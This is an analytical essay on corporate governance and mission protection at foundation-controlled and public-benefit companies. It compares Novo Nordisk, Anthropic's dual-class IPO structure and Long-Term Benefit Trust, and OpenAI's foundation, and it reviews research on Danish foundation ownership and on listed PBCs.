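A foundation that controls a company may still care a great deal about the company's share price. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, is a recent example. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's shares, close to the 26% of OpenAI that the OpenAI Foundation held after the recapitalization. But it has about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry ten times as many votes as those on the stock exchange.

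The Foundation exists to give its companies a stable base and to support science and humanitarian work. Novo Nordisk's articles of association also commit the company to acting in a financially, environmentally and socially responsible way. Investors therefore bought shares in a company whose controlling owner had aims besides profit but had never promised to put them first.

Novo Nordisk's shares lost about two-thirds of their value between mid-2024 and October 2025, as the American company Eli Lilly took obesity-drug customers from it. Novo Nordisk announced in May 2025 that its chief executive would leave, and in September that it would cut about 9,000 jobs. The Foundation also wanted a largely new board, while the existing directors preferred to add a few people and keep some continuity.

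On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had once run the company, accused the board of reacting too slowly to changes in the American market. Shareholders elected Sørensen as the company's chair on 14 November. Some investors disliked having one man chair both bodies, but the Foundation had enough votes to elect him on its own.

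This was consistent with the Foundation's purposes, which include supporting the company, and a weaker Novo Nordisk would eventually mean less money for research grants. But after the share price fell, the Foundation very quickly used its control to demand better commercial performance.

The OpenAI Foundation has the same kind of power and a similar reason to use it, since nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Its only purpose is the mission, so it would have to justify such a step differently. Its directors could easily argue that a board that had let the share price collapse was endangering the money OpenAI needs to build AGI. Bret Taylor also chairs both the foundation's board and the company's, an arrangement that worried some investors at Novo Nordisk.

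### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI, is also a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company warns buyers that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has to balance shareholders' interests against its public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

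Altman's promise is stronger than a duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, because he told Vanity Fair that the mission comes first in any conflict. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 closely, thinks the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would slow frontier AI only along with the rest of the industry. If so, Anthropic has told investors less about a costly pause than Altman told Fortune. It is hard to know how much of this gap reflects different intentions, since Anthropic's lawyers had to stand behind a prospectus and Altman was speaking to magazines.

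Some of Anthropic's other pledges are easier to check. ABC News reports that the company has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Both pledges concern what happens to the money after Anthropic has earned it, and neither requires the company to turn down a profitable product.

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A is for sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. The filing divides the votes like this:

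| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
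| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's Class N is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's, which exists to give the Foundation control.

The public cannot elect any Anthropic director without the founders' support. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Shareholders vote on the other three, but the founders have 50.1% of that vote, so even an investor who bought every Class A share could not outvote them.

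### How Anthropic's trust works

The trust has five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes rules meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Anthropic created the Class T stock for them at the end of an early funding round. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors they could choose was to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

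In April 2026, the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave their appointees a majority on the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to his own question in an online discussion about whether the trust now really elects most of the board.

Critics had doubted the trust's power for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, warned that an agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if its drafters didn't intend that. The post also cited OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a reason not to assume that those who hold power on paper hold it in practice.

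The main weakness is that others can overrule the trustees. Before the public filing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement, a power Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch". Fortune was describing the paper by Fried and Reiter, who consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. This power protects shareholders from trustees who destroy the company's value for no good purpose, but it also lets shareholders remove trustees who are doing their job at a high cost. Mowshowitz finds that in the structure Anthropic took to the stock market, the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

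OpenAI's Foundation is harder to overrule than Anthropic's trustees, because shareholders cannot take away its Class N rights without its consent. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so Anthropic's trustees seem better placed to disagree with management.

### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day, from the IPO price of $83 to just over $97.

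Anthropic's shares then fell more than 10% on the second day as investors sold AI stocks generally (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). On 24 November they fell another 9% and traded below the IPO price (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*), having lost more than 14% since the first close. They rose 11% on 4 December to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*), so the previous close must have been about $82.80, just under the IPO price.

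Anthropic's unusual structure may have pushed its share price down, but a few days of prices cannot separate that from other causes. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to "discount the stock". *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) listed governance and the number of shares that might come up for sale as possible reasons for the weak first week. Anthropic fell on 23 November while the wider market rose strongly. But the next day two other AI companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell about 8%, almost as much as Anthropic.

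Investors paid $81.3 billion in Anthropic's IPO even though they cannot choose its board, so limiting investors' power need not prevent OpenAI from raising money. They may have accepted the terms because they liked Anthropic's finances. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and had $131 billion on hand before it listed. OpenAI has much larger losses, so investors may be less willing to accept such terms from it.

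Anthropic may not stay so comfortable. By Mowshowitz's count, it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience during its first years on the market while it uses up billions of dollars.

There is no public case yet of Anthropic choosing between its mission and its share price since it listed. Its earlier record is mixed. It accepted a damaging dispute with the Pentagon rather than drop limits on military use of its models, but in the same period it gave up its commitment to pause training. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly".

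### What studies of foundation-owned companies found

Four companies are too few to show what usually happens. Economists have studied foundation ownership most thoroughly in Denmark, where foundations also control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk.

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of this work. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundations keep their companies longer than other owners do. These companies also replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite an estimate from this research that such companies are about six times as likely as others to last several decades.

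These results suggest that a foundation can help a company plan beyond the next quarter, which fits the mild version of Altman's promise well. They are much less informative about the strong version, because the researchers measured survival, debt and profits. A foundation-owned brewery can do well on all three without giving up money for a social purpose.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation was from the business it owned, including how far the two boards overlapped. Companies performed better financially when the separation was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen favour the explanation that directors who are further removed from a business judge it more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

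OpenAI's boards have very little of this distance. The Danish study weakens OpenAI's argument that sharing directors improves oversight, but it only partly supports the company's critics. Distance went with higher profits in the study, so a more separate OpenAI Foundation might simply become a more demanding investor, as Novo Nordisk's foundation did. Separate directors would help the mission only if they also judged the company by it.

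The main problem with all of this research is selection, because founders tend to give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. Suppose 100 companies start in the same year and the owners of the ten strongest later give them to foundations. Those ten will probably outlive most of the others even if the foundations do nothing useful. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, but they cannot easily measure a founder's judgement or the quality of a brand. Selection could also explain the results on distance, if well-run foundations are more likely to choose separate boards.

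Denmark also differs from the United States in that its authorities have long experience of supervising foundations that own businesses. Many of the Danish companies sell fairly predictable products, and none was spending more than its revenue to develop a new technology before its rivals.

### What is known about listed PBCs

There is even less evidence on listed PBCs. ABC News names the spectacles company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, and notes that all listed PBCs are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

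In 2021 Veeva, already a listed company, asked its shareholders to approve a change to the PBC form, and about 99% of the votes cast were in favour. That year, campaigners proposed the same change at other listed companies against management's wishes, and typically won only a few percent of the vote. Shareholders seem willing to accept the form when managers they trust ask for it. But managers choose when to ask, and Veeva was growing and profitable, so its vote is weak evidence about how investors would treat a company in trouble.

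Lemonade remained a public benefit corporation while its shares lost more than 90% of their value between early 2021 and 2023. This shows that a company can keep the legal form through a crash, but not that Lemonade gave up profit for its public benefit.

In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Fisch and Solomon examined the stated purposes of the most economically important PBCs and concluded that most were too vague to have legal significance or to serve as a reliable check on the company. They also found that shareholders control a PBC much as they control an ordinary corporation. OpenAI's mission is as broad as any of the purposes they criticise, but its safety rule and the Foundation's power to appoint directors go beyond the standard PBC form.

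PBC status may matter most when someone offers to buy the whole company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that, in Gadinis' view, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he would run it badly. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the harm to the public against the price.

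Selection bias also limits this evidence, because companies choose whether to become PBCs, and those whose investors dislike the idea presumably either never try it or drop it before listing. Few PBCs are listed, and most of those have been public for only a few years, so researchers cannot yet say with any confidence whether the form changes what companies do when their shares fall.

### Which promises lasted

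The promises that lasted had some protection from shareholders, were specific, or belonged to companies that could pay their own way. OpenAI has some of these advantages:

| | Google | Etsy | Novo Nordisk | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can other shareholders take over the board? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can a body outside management dismiss directors for the mission's sake? | No | No | Yes, but it has used this power for commercial reasons | Yes, but founders and employees can overrule it | Yes, but most of its members are also on the company's board |
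| What was specific enough to check? | No quarterly profit forecasts | Its certification | The foundation's control | Gifts of stock | The safety rule |
| Could the business pay its own way? | Yes | Barely | Yes | Recently, but with huge bills to come | No |

Companies seem to need protection from shareholders to keep a promise that becomes expensive. Etsy lacked that protection and quickly gave in to them. OpenAI has strong protection, at least on paper. But Google shows that protection is not enough, because the people it protects can change their minds.

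Specific promises lasted better when they were easy to keep. Google could go on refusing to forecast its profits with little difficulty, whereas Etsy's certification was just as clear but lapsed once keeping it meant changing the company's legal form. OpenAI's most specific commitment is its safety rule, which could become very expensive to follow. The rest of Altman's promise, on matters such as prices and advertising, is vaguer, more like Google's "Don't Be Evil".

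OpenAI compares worst on its finances. Google was already profitable when Page and Brin wrote their letter, and Novo Nordisk could lose two-thirds of its market value without having to sell new shares to survive. OpenAI lacks that financial security. One commentator told Fortune in June that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.
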